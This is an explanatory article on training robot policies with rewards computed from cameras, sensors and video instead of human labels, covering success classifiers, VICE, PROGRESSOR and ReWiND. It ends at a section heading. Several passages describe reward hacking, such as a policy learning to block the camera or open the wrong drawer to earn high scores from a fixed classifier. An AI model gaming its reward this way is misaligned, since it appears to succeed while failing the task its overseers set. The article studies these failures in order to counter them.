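# Training robots on signals from cameras, sensors and human reactions instead of manual labels

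## How robots learn from rewards, and what people do in the process

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from recorded examples or from practice, so engineers do not have to program each motion. A robot that practises needs some measure of how well each attempt went. People have usually supplied that measure by marking attempts as successes or failures, writing formulas that score the robot's movements, or watching two recordings and picking the better one. Researchers are increasingly trying to compute it instead from cameras, touch sensors or the reactions of people watching.

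A robot arm in front of a cabinet with three stacked drawers might be told to "open the middle drawer". Many times a second, a program called the *policy* takes in the camera images and the angles of the arm's joints and outputs the next small movement. Papers write the policy as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ given observation $o$. A *rollout* (also "trajectory" or "episode") is a recording of everything the robot sensed and did while the policy ran, from the closed drawer until the drawer is open or the time is up. A *demonstration* is a recording of the same task done correctly, usually by a person who steers the arm.

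Engineers used to build a robot's perception, planning and motor control as separate modules, and many still do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes newer "end-to-end" systems that learn a direct mapping from sensor data to actions. This mapping, called a policy, is typically a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. There are two main ways to decide which adjustments to make.

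### Copying and practising

In *imitation learning*, the policy copies demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats them as a set of pairs, each matching what the robot sensed with what the person made it do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes training as lowering the average gap between the policy's action and the expert's over all such pairs. After enough drawer demonstrations, the policy responds to an image of the gripper just short of the middle handle with roughly the movement a person would have made.

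With imitation, nobody has to score the robot's movements, and the arm does not have to find good ones by trial and error, as *LeRobot* (2026) points out. But the method assumes that the demonstrator acted well, and it copes badly with its own small errors. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of anywhere it went in the demonstrations, the next image is unfamiliar, so the next movement is a little worse and the drift grows. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives these compounding errors as one reason to go beyond imitation. The other is that a robot that only imitates can at best perform as well as the demonstrations.

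*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. At each step $t$ of an attempt the robot receives a number, the *reward* $r_t$. The sum over the attempt is the return,

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T,$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest average return. (Many versions multiply $r_t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that early success counts for more than late success.) Movements that led to high returns become more frequent and the rest become rarer. The arm may in this way find a quicker grip on the handle than any demonstrator used. It needs many attempts to do so, which is one reason why, according to *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025), researchers commonly run this kind of learning in simulation before they test the policy on a real robot.

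Imitation and reinforcement learning are often used together, with demonstrations to get the policy started and practice to improve it. People need to provide good examples for imitation and a good numerical reward for reinforcement learning. Anything they want but leave out of the reward has no influence on the practice.

### The human jobs in a training run

An ordinary training run takes a lot of human labour. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns tasks such as pushing a memory card into its slot. To apply this procedure to the drawer, an operator would first steer the arm to collect images, typically 200 of the finished task and 1,000 of the task unfinished. These images are used to train a *success detector*, here a small network that decides from an image whether the job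 is done. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and practice begins. Before each new attempt, a scripted motion or a person shuts the drawer again. During practice, the operator keeps hold of a 3D mouse and takes over when the arm gets stuck or starts to go wrong, often at first and less often as the policy improves. *PAKT* (2026) has a similar arrangement, in which the operator holds down a button to pause the policy and can then guide the arm directly.

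The jobs described so far, demonstrating, resetting the scene and intervening, are three of the six that people do in such runs. The other three are all kinds of judging.

Engineers tend to complain about writing reward formulas. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) gives a ten-term formula for opening a drawer. While the drawer is shut, the robot earns twice the distance by which its gripper has moved closer to the handle. It earns 1 for grasping the handle, twice the distance by which the drawer has moved towards its goal of 45 cm, 1 for letting go of the open drawer, twice the distance gained on the way back to a resting position, and 2.5 for complete success. It loses 1 for picking the wrong object or handle and 1 for leaving the area in front of the drawer. It also loses points for a stray grip and for moving its base about.

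Someone had to choose each of those weights, and *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes such formulas as brittle and the result of long trial and error. The formula also requires the position of the handle and the distance the drawer has moved. A simulator can supply both. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) notes that in a real room, researchers have had to install equipment to get such measurements, for instance a motion-capture system or a sensor fixed to a door.

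Labelling outcomes is simpler because a person only watches each attempt and marks it as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues build their reward on one such label per attempt. Comparing attempts takes even less work. The annotator sees two attempts and says which was better, and a model then has to turn many such choices into a score. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's preferences may not fit any single consistent score. It also lists more laborious forms of judging, such as marking the frame at which the task succeeds or drawing a curve of how the reward should rise and fall over an attempt.

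A *perception-based signal* is any training signal that a computer derives from sensor data, such as images, touch readings, or a watching person's facial expressions or brain activity, without anyone deliberately judging each attempt. It is meant to spare people from writing long reward formulas, scoring large numbers of attempts or comparing attempts with one another. When a trained model produces the signal, that model is called a *reward model*.

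Even if the judging is fully automated, the other three jobs remain. Somebody or something must close the drawer after the arm opens it, and Zhu and colleagues therefore treat learning without resets as a requirement separate from the reward. Demonstrations are still useful for getting started, and someone may still have to stop the arm from breaking the cabinet. People also still do some of the judging in advance. The success detector in the training run above grades attempts by itself, but only after a person has supplied 1,200 labelled images for that one task. Whether a signal saves work therefore depends on how much preparation it needs and how many tasks can share that preparation. The hope of sharing it across many tasks drives much of the research. *Foundation Reward Models for Robot Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, identifies the reliance on people, for demonstrations in one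 method and for engineered rewards in the other, as the field's basic bottleneck.

### What the reward measures, and when it arrives

Rewards differ in when they are given and how finely they measure success. An end-of-attempt reward scores the whole rollout once, while a per-step reward gives a number at every moment or at regular intervals. A *success mark* has two values, usually 1 if the task is done, such as a drawer being open, and 0 otherwise. A *progress score* estimates how far the attempt has come, such as 0.5 for a drawer halfway out.

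The two distinctions are independent. Lee and colleagues give each whole attempt a progress score from 1 to 5, partly because people find this scale easier to apply consistently than a continuous one. *PAKT* instead marks success at every step, giving a reward of 1 when the success detector's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

Success marks are easy to define, but they make learning slow. Suppose that opening the drawer takes four stages (reach the handle, grip it, pull, let go) and that an untrained policy has a one in five chance of getting through each. It completes all four about once in 625 attempts, and the other 624 score zero. An attempt in which the gripper closed on the handle and slipped at the last moment scores the same as one in which the arm hit the table, so the reward does not favour the first over the second. The rare success is not very informative either, because it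 attaches a single number to hundreds of movements, some of which helped while others were useless or had to be undone. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

People can make up for a sparse reward with more of the other kinds of work. In the run described above, demonstrations and interventions take the arm to the open drawer early and often, so that training does not have to wait for luck. Another remedy is to spread the final verdict backwards over the attempt. Amin and colleagues do it with the following rule, where $T$ is the last step and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant:

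$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

A success at step 60 has a return of −60 and a success at step 100 a return of −100, so faster successes score higher, and failures score lowest. A second network, called a *value function*, then learns to predict from the current images how much return is still to come. If it predicts −60 before a stretch of ten movements and −40 after it, those ten movements brought the goal 20 steps closer. That is 10 points better than expected, so training can reinforce those movements in particular. This turns one human label per attempt into feedback on each part of the attempt, but the feedback is only as good as the value function's predictions.

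A progress score gives such feedback directly. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is harder to get right than a success mark because the model has to place the present moment within a longer course of events. A single image of a gripper on the handle of a half-open drawer does not show whether the arm is pulling the drawer out or pushing it back in. Progress also depends on the instruction, so the same image can show one task nearly finished or another barely begun.

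### Perceived and true success

When a model supplies the reward, each attempt can be judged in two ways. *Perceived success* is how well the robot did according to the reward model. *True success* is how well it did by a measurement that does not depend on that model, such as a position sensor in the drawer, the internal state of a simulator or a careful human check. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures both by taking the highest progress that the reward model predicts in each attempt and the highest ground-truth reward that the robot achieves, then averaging each across attempts.

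In the cabinet task, a robot told to open the middle drawer may open the upper one instead. The arm grips the handle, pulls smoothly and withdraws, and the camera records a competent motion that begins with a closed drawer and ends with an open one. If the reward model responds mainly to the look of a drawer opening and only weakly to the word "middle", it gives a high score, so perceived success is high while true success is zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses this task, calls such an attempt a *wrong-object failure*. The ten-term formula deducted points for this mistake because its writer had anticipated it. A model that scores video penalizes it only if the model has learned to do so in training.

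Camera images sometimes don't show whether a robot has succeeded. In the last stage of putting a plug into a socket, for example, they may not show that the plug is only partly in, so *HiL-ResRL* (2026) keeps a person in charge of marking success.

A *false positive* is a failed attempt that a reward model scores as a success. A medical test may produce false positives at a known rate, but in reinforcement learning the rate can change, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whether or not it deserves the score. If opening the wrong, upper drawer is easier for the arm and earns the same reward, the robot may well do it more often with practice. Behaviour that raises the reward without achieving the intended task is called *reward hacking*. The opposite error, a low score for good work, stalls learning because the policy isn't rewarded for what it should repeat.

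### Four views and three questions

Researchers hold four broad views on where the reward signal should come from. Some would take it from the robot's own sensors, such as cameras and touch sensors. Others would use the order of frames in a video. In a recording of a drawer being opened properly, later frames are closer to the goal, so a frame's time can serve as its label. A third group favors vision-language models, which are trained on images or video together with text, because they want a model that can score any task from a sentence. They disagree about whether a general model is good enough or must first be trained on examples of failure. A fourth group would use involuntary reactions from people in the room, such as a wince or a change in brain activity.

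These camps disagree on three questions. Does a robot trained on such a signal learn to do the task, or only to look as if it has? Does a reward model's accuracy on a test set show that it is safe to train on? Does the approach extend to many tasks and save human work once preparation, resets and supervision are counted?

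## The view that a robot's own sensors can grade its attempts

Many tasks leave a physical trace that a sensor can read. When a gripper holds an object, for instance, its fingers can't close all the way. Researchers who hold this view want robots to read such traces after every attempt and use them as labels. Each label then costs almost nothing, and a robot can collect them for weeks without anyone judging its work. The labels also record what happened to the object, whereas a person marking up photographs has to guess which movements would have worked.

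### Grasping robots that labelled their own attempts

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) started from two problems with human labels for grasping. A robot can grip most objects in many places, so an annotator can't mark every place, and an unmarked one may still be good. People also tend to choose places based on what an object is for, such as the handle of a cup, although other parts might work just as well.

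Pinto and Gupta put a two-armed Baxter robot at a table cluttered with objects. For each attempt, software found a region of the camera image that contained something, moved a hand to 25 cm above it and chose a random point and angle for the grip. The hand closed and rose 20 cm, and the attempt was labeled by whether the gripper's force sensor then detected that it was holding anything. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. The robot made 50,567 attempts in 700 hours.

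Random grips worked about 8% of the time. Pinto and Gupta used these attempts to train a neural network that took in a small patch of the image and predicted, for each of 18 angles, whether a grip at its centre would hold. Each attempt tested only one angle, so its label adjusted only one of the 18 outputs. When the network chose the grips, the success rate during data collection rose to 38%. On a balanced set of attempts with unfamiliar objects, the final network predicted the outcome correctly 79.5% of the time, against 62% for the best hand-written rule. When the robot used the network in tests, it succeeded in 66% of its tries with unfamiliar objects and 73% with familiar ones.

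About 2,000 attempts chosen by the network improved its accuracy more than 20,000 random ones, because they included grips that it had wrongly predicted would hold.

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, ran the same kind of experiment, using between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time to make over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. They detected success in two ways. The first was to check whether the fingers had stopped more than 1 cm apart, which meant something was between them. This test often missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin with its arm out of view, opened the gripper over the bin and took a second photograph. If the two pictures differed, an object had fallen out of the gripper.

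One label served for every moment of an attempt. Suppose the gripper passes through the positions $p_1, \dots, p_T$, closes at the last one, and the check returns $\ell = 1$ for success or $\ell = 0$ for failure. The attempt then yields $T$ training examples,

$$(I_t,\; p_T - p_t,\; \ell), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

each of which pairs the image $I_t$ with the movement from that point to the place where the gripper closed. From these examples a network learned to predict the probability that a given movement, followed by closing the gripper, would end in a successful grasp. In use, the robot sampled 64 candidate movements, refined them over three rounds around the best six, started on the winner and then repeated the calculation with a new image, two to five times a second. The scheme assumes that a detour does no harm, which is not quite true if the gripper nudges an object on the way. Levine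 and colleagues interpret it as a form of reinforcement learning in which a successful grasp earns 1 and a failed one 0.

In 100 attempts to pick unfamiliar objects from a bin, the robot failed 20% of the time. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed 35% of the time, and a version that chose its grip once and did not look again failed 43%. More training data reduced failures. When the robot had to empty the bin, it failed in 47.5% of its first 30 grasps after training on roughly the first eighth of the data, 25% after half and 17.5% after all of it. A person would need more than 1,100 hours to label 800,000 attempts, even at five seconds each.

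Grasping suits this method unusually well because dropping the object both tests the grip and resets the scene for the next attempt, and because picking up any object counts as a success. A gap between the fingers suggests that the robot is holding something, but not whether it is a stapler or a sponge, so the same check could not grade a robot told to fetch the stapler.

### Recognising success from photographs

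When a robot's body can't feel the result of a task, engineers can fit sensors to the scene, such as thermal cameras that follow a poured liquid. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that each new task needs its own equipment. For the task of draping a cloth over a box, they also tried a reward based only on how close the robot's hand was to where it should finish. The hand moved in a straight line to the right place, but the cloth did not end up over the box.

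A camera can see the cloth, provided that some model can judge the image. A *success classifier* is a success detector trained on example images. Given an image $s$, it outputs a probability $p(y=1 \mid s)$ that the task is done, and the reward is usually the logarithm of that probability:

$$r(s) = \log p(y = 1 \mid s).$$

The reward is 0 when the classifier outputs a 100% probability of success, −0.7 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. This probability often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the reward can give some guidance before the first success.

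Classifiers can also represent goals that a single target picture can't. Singh and colleagues had a robot put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and it usually used the nearest one. A robot trained to match one photograph would have carried the book to the same slot every time.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

The simplest procedure is to train the classifier once, freeze it and let the robot practise. For the drawer task, an engineer might collect images of the middle drawer open and images of it closed while the arm moves at random. The classifier learns to separate the two sets. During practice, the arm then reaches positions that random movement never produced, including one where it blocks the camera's view of the drawer. Neither set contains an image like this, so training has not determined what the classifier should output, and it might happen to output 0.7.

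Blocking the view then earns a reward of $\log 0.7 \approx -0.4$, while a plainly closed drawer that the classifier rates at 0.05 earns $-3.0$. The arm therefore blocks the camera more and more often, which raises perceived success even though the drawer stays shut. The score for blocking the view never falls because the classifier is frozen.

The policy can exploit any error in which the classifier scores an image too highly, not just this one. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier avoids the problem only if its failure examples cover everything the robot could encounter. They trained real robots on three tasks using fixed classifiers, and the policies failed all ten trials of each task.

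### Training the classifier against the policy

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed continuing to train the classifier while the robot practises. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the user. In each cycle, the robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches. VICE then trains the classifier to distinguish the user's examples from these states, all of which it treats as failures, and trains the policy on the updated reward. If the arm has started to block the camera, images of the blocked view are added to the failures, so the classifier's output for them falls and blocking the view no longer brings a high reward.

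As the policy improves, VICE will treat some successful states as failures. The damage is limited because the user's success examples include similar images, so the classifier gives both groups about even odds of being successes. A blocked view occurs only among the failures, so its score can fall towards zero.

VICE also builds the policy into the classifier's formula. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the classifier's output is

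$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the learned measure of success and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes that action. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $D/(1-D) = p_\theta/\pi$, this simplifies to

$$r(s,a) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The first term rewards the policy for reaching states that resemble success. The second gives a larger reward for actions that the policy seldom takes, which keeps its behaviour varied. Because the formula accounts separately for how often the policy takes each action, $p_\theta$ does not have to be low for an action merely because that action is common.

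Fu and colleagues compared VICE in simulation with a classifier trained once on success examples and the states of a randomly moving robot. They also compared it with the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The figures below are average final distances from the goal over five runs, with training that rewarded success at every step.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success mark |
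|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 m from its goal and, because of that distance, made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. Training with VICE worked better than training with the true success mark in two of the three tasks. The true mark was error-free but sparse, whereas the learned reward rose as the robot approached the goal. The evidence for this advantage is stronger for pushing than for crawling, where results with the true mark varied widely between runs.

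These results took a lot of data. VICE needed hundreds or thousands of success examples, each including the robot's action as well as the state. It also trained only on experience from the latest policy. This meant millions of steps of practice, as Singh and colleagues note, which is too many for a real arm.

### Asking a person about the most convincing images

Singh and colleagues reduced these demands enough to use the method on a real arm. Their version stores all the robot's past experience and draws its failure examples from it, so old attempts remain useful. The user supplies photographs of success without actions, and the program samples the missing actions from the current policy.

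The program also puts a few questions to a person during practice. At fixed intervals it goes through the images recorded since the last question and selects the one with the highest predicted chance of success,

$$k = \arg\max_t \; \log p(y = 1 \mid s_t).$$

The operator then says whether the image shows the finished task. If so, the image joins the success examples. If not, nothing needs to change, because VICE already treats all the robot's own states as failures.

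Singh and colleagues asked about the images that the classifier rated most highly. They found that a common rule in machine learning, asking about the most uncertain cases, did not work very well. They needed the classifier to avoid rewarding failures, even if it was inaccurate elsewhere, and the policy can learn to repeat a failure only if the classifier gives it a high score.

The tests used a Sawyer arm whose policy received camera images but no joint angles. For each task, the user provided 80 photographs of successful outcomes. The table shows success rates over ten trials for a fixed classifier, VICE alone, questions alone, and VICE combined with questions.

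| Real-robot task | Questions | Practice | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method therefore used between 105 and 155 human-labelled images per task. VICE alone may have failed with the mug because a network can memorise as few as 80 photographs, and it then gives little reward to a real success that looks slightly different. The method that only asks questions uses about 0.1% of what the robot records, which was too little for the book. Ten trials per task is a small test, but the combined method also did best, or tied for best, on all three tasks that Singh and colleagues simulated, with five runs of each method.

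### Classifiers in human-in-the-loop training

More recent work on real robots has had good results with a simpler classifier. Luo and colleagues train a success detector on 1,200 images and use it to reward the robot during practice, without continually retraining it against the policy. An operator collects the images in about five minutes by steering the arm through the task about ten times. The detector usually classifies more than 95% of held-out images correctly, and the operator collects extra examples of any mistakes that matter. The only hand-written part of the reward is a small penalty for needless gripper movements in grasping tasks.

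With this reward and the human corrections described earlier, the policies reached a 100% success rate on every task. The tasks included fitting computer parts, assembling a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, and fitting a timing belt took 6. After the arm had fitted a memory card, a solid-state drive and a USB cable to a motherboard, the computer started up, which is evidence that the robot had done the task and not only triggered its success detector.

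This result is very different from the zeros that Singh and colleagues recorded for fixed classifiers. Luo and colleagues did not test why, but their procedure differs in ways that probably help. A person produces the failure images while doing the task, so the images show the arm near the goal with the job unfinished, which are the cases a classifier most needs to get right. Demonstrations and corrections keep the robot's practice close to situations that the images cover. An operator watching the robot can also notice when it earns reward without completing the task and collect extra examples in response, which is roughly what VICE does automatically.

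The threshold for counting an image as a success also gives some protection against false positives. *PAKT* uses a threshold of 0.85, which reduces false positives but misses some real successes. This is usually a good tradeoff when a policy is trained to maximize its score.

### One check for each task

The main objection to this view is that each check serves only one task. The gap between a robot's fingers can't show whether a cloth is straight, and a classifier trained on pictures of a memory card is no use for a task with a cabinet. Hand-written checks can be fragile even on the task they were written for. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that tracks coloured pixels in part of the camera image to decide whether an object is in place. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also calls task-specific rewards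 brittle, and trains vision-language models to supply rewards for many tasks instead. Singh and colleagues concede that their own method carries nothing over from one task to the next.

Defenders can reply that a new check takes little human time to set up. In the procedure of Luo and colleagues, collecting images for the classifier takes five minutes, and the robot then practices for at least an hour with an operator at hand. A more general check would save only those five minutes.

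Gumbsch and colleagues make the check from recordings that a robotics team often has anyway. They take between 3 and 10 demonstrations in which a person has labelled when the task is complete, and cut them into clips that stop at different points. A vision-language model judges from a written instruction whether each clip shows success. A second model sees examples of its mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

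$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The second rate has only a small weight in the score, which makes avoiding false positives the priority, for the same reason that Singh and colleagues asked about high-scoring images. But an instruction that leads the model to reject every clip scores 1.00, close to the perfect score of 1.01, and once the search has found such an instruction, it rarely goes on to find a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result. ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents write the checks, aims to remove still more of the human work.

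Checks that take little work to set up are most useful when a robot will repeat a known task many times, as on an assembly line. At five minutes each, a thousand tasks would need about 83 hours of image collection, which is practical if the cameras and surroundings stay the same. A household robot gets new requests in rooms that nobody has photographed for it, and its owner would have to supply examples before it could practise each new task. Singh and colleagues suggested training one classifier on data from many tasks, so that it could use what it had learned to handle new tasks with fewer examples.

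## The view that the order of frames in a video is a label for progress

The order of frames in a video is a more general label for progress than a check built for one task, which rarely helps with the next. In a recording of a task done well, most frames are a little closer to the goal than the ones before, so some researchers use a frame's position in the video as its progress score.

### Time as a free label

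For a successful video of $T$ frames, the simplest target for frame $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

Suppose a ten-frame video shows the arm opening the middle drawer. Frame 1, with the drawer shut, gets a label of 0.1. Frame 4, where the gripper reaches the handle, gets 0.4. Frame 7, with the drawer halfway out, gets 0.7, and frame 10, with the drawer fully open, gets 1. A success mark would give the first nine frames 0 and the last frame 1.

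A network learns to predict these numbers from the images. When the robot later practises, its progress at a given frame is unknown, so the network estimates it from the camera image. If the training has worked, the estimate reaches about 0.4 in an attempt where the gripper slips off the handle, and stays near 0.1 in one where the arm hits the table.

Frame order is attractive mainly because it supplies so much labeled data. One minute of video at 30 frames per second yields 1,800 labels without an annotator. The video needs no record of joint angles or motor commands, so a network can train on film of people doing housework as well as on recordings of robots. Progress also runs from 0 to 1 for every task, so one network can train on all of them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes time order as the most common source of progress labels that don't require people to annotate individual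 videos.

There is also a theoretical argument for the target. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it succeeds, an attempt that finishes at step $T$ has a remaining return of $-(T-t)$ at step $t$. Dividing by $T$ and adding 1 gives $t/T$, the fraction of time elapsed. For a demonstrator who wastes no movement, this fraction is therefore the value function on a different scale.

### From distances between images to progress scores

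Early work used time less directly. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2017), Sermanet and colleagues computed rewards by using a vision network to measure how similar images were. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2018), they trained the network to give similar embeddings to frames that are close in time and different embeddings to frames that are far apart. The robot then earns reward as the embedding of its current view gets closer to that of a goal image.

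Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of this approach in *PROGRESSOR*. The result can depend on the video's frame rate, and a distance is the same in both directions, although opening a drawer may be much harder than closing it.

Ma and colleagues' *VIP* (2022) also uses distances between embeddings, but trains them differently. If $\phi(o)$ is the embedding of image $o$ and $g$ is the goal image, the closeness of $o$ to the goal is

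$$S(o; g) = -\lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert_2,$$

and the reward for moving from one image to the next is the gain in closeness,

$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}; g) = S(o_{t+1}; g) - S(o_t; g).$$

If a movement cuts the distance to the goal from 5.0 to 4.6, the robot earns 0.4. If the next one raises it to 4.9, the robot loses 0.3.

VIP trains $S$ to behave like a value function for reaching the goal. It pulls together the embeddings of frames that are far apart in time, such as the start and end of a clip, and pushes neighbouring frames apart, the opposite of the time-contrastive rule. Pushing neighbouring frames apart makes each step of the video cover some distance. Otherwise, the network could give every image the same embedding. *Foundation Reward Models for Robot Learning* describes this kind of training as appealing because it can learn from unstructured human videos and then supply rewards for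 robot tasks without any robot data.

### PROGRESSOR and the push-back

PROGRESSOR predicts progress directly instead of measuring a distance. Its network receives an initial image $o_i$, a current image $o_j$ and a goal image $o_g$ from the same video, and the target is

$$\delta = \frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}.$$

If frame 20 is the start, frame 120 is the goal and frame 50 is the current image, the target is 30/100, or 0.3. Any three frames in order make a training example, so a 100-frame clip provides 161,700 examples.

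Camera motion and repeated movements can make progress hard to read from three images. The network therefore outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training compares it with a narrow distribution centred on $\delta$ and reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The reward is

$$r = \mu - 0.4\,H, \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2),$$

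where $H$, the entropy, grows with the network's uncertainty. Two images with the same estimated progress of 0.5 can earn quite different rewards. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the reward is 0.85, and with $\sigma = 0.4$ it is 0.30.

The uncertainty term helps only if the network is uncertain when it ought to be. Like a fixed success classifier, it may give confident high scores to images unlike any it trained on, and a robot that has just started to practise produces many of those. Ayalew and colleagues deal with this by continuing to train the network during practice, in a step that they call *push-back*. For images from the robot's own attempts, the new target for the mean is

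$$\mu_{\text{target}} = 0.9\,\mu.$$

An image that scores 0.80 gets a target of 0.72, then 0.65, and so on. The network also keeps training on the expert videos with their original labels, which counteracts the drop for images that look like expert work. VICE does much the same with a success classifier. In both methods, push-back also lowers the scores of good attempts once the robot performs well.

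Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR in simulation on six tasks, with 100 expert videos per task, 1.5 million steps of practice and five runs of each method. In drawer opening and hammering, PROGRESSOR overtook the five alternatives after 10% of the practice. It also did well at opening a door and inserting a peg, where almost all the others failed. Push-back mattered most in door opening and hammering. In the simplest task, moving the hand to a point, the robot succeeded early but got worse with further practice. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was by then penalising behaviour close to the expert's. A time-contrastive network trained only on expert videos, and not updated during practice, failed all six tasks.

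*ProgAgent* (2026) keeps the same progress target but changes the push-back. It moves predictions for the robot's own images towards a distribution with zero mean and high variance, so that unfamiliar images receive low progress estimates with low confidence.

For the tests on a real arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained PROGRESSOR on about 1.3 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person videos of people working in their kitchens. In some training examples, they replaced the current image with one from an unrelated video and set the label to −1. The network then scored robot recordings without further training on robots.

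Each of the four robot tasks had 40 recordings, of which 20 were deliberate failures. In the failed drawer openings, for example, the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres. The policy imitated all the recordings, but the training weighted each moment by

$$e^{0.1\,\hat r},$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. One extra point of predicted reward thus made a moment count about 10.5% more. Over 20 trials per task, this policy had a higher average success rate than plain imitation and than policies weighted by VIP, by R3M (another representation trained on time) or by a general vision-language model. The advantage was largest in drawer opening and in pushing a block towards a cup. In drawer closing and in putting a cup in a box, the vision-language model did about as well.

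VIP and R3M had trained on the same kitchen videos, so the comparison between the three is fair. But the robot learned from a fixed set of recordings, without practising, so it had no chance to discover movements that PROGRESSOR overrates. The real-robot tests also did not use push-back, according to the supplement to *PROGRESSOR*. These tests are evidence that a network trained on human video can pick out the useful parts of a robot's recordings. The evidence that its reward remains reliable while a policy tries to maximise it comes only from simulation.

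### Making failures by playing video backwards

Push-back needs the robot's own attempts, which exist only once practice has begun. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial failures from the successful videos before practice begins. For example, if a video of an arm gripping a cup is followed by its last second in reverse, the arm appears to grip the cup and then let go.

ReWiND's reward model $R$ receives the video so far, $o_{1:t}$, and an instruction $z$ such as "close the door". Its basic training reduces

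$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2.$$

The first sum fits the time target. The second uses a video unrelated to the instruction, for which the correct score is always 0. This discourages the model from rewarding irrelevant motion, but a random video will seldom be as similar to the right one as the upper drawer is to the middle one.

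The program creates an example of failure by picking a random frame $i$, keeping the video up to that point and appending the previous $k$ frames in reverse order. The target for the $t$-th reversed frame is $(i-t)/T$. In the ten-frame drawer video, with $i = 6$ and $k = 3$, the model is trained on frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, and the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The same image of a gripper on the handle appears both while the targets rise and while they fall.

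As a second precaution, ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame. A network that processes a video usually receives a position marker for every frame, because without these markers it cannot tell a pull from a push. But with a marker on every frame, the model could predict progress from the markers instead of the images.

The model trained on five demonstrations for each of about 20 tasks, along with about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. A policy learned first from the same demonstrations, then practised new tasks with ReWiND's reward. On eight new tasks in simulation, it reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, against about 40% for the best alternative. Both figures leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the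 alternative reward, success rose only from 8% to 10%.

In these runs, an operator still reset the scene and told the system when an attempt had succeeded, which triggered a bonus on top of the progress score. Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered using a high progress score to detect success instead, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks. Relying on the operator also limited what a policy could gain by merely looking successful. The bonus does not explain the improvement, though, because a policy trained in simulation on the bonus alone had a success rate near zero.

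The reward model also gave poor scores to a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge and scrubbed a plate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the camera's view was partly blocked and the Open-X data lacked two-armed robots.

### What value-order correlation measures

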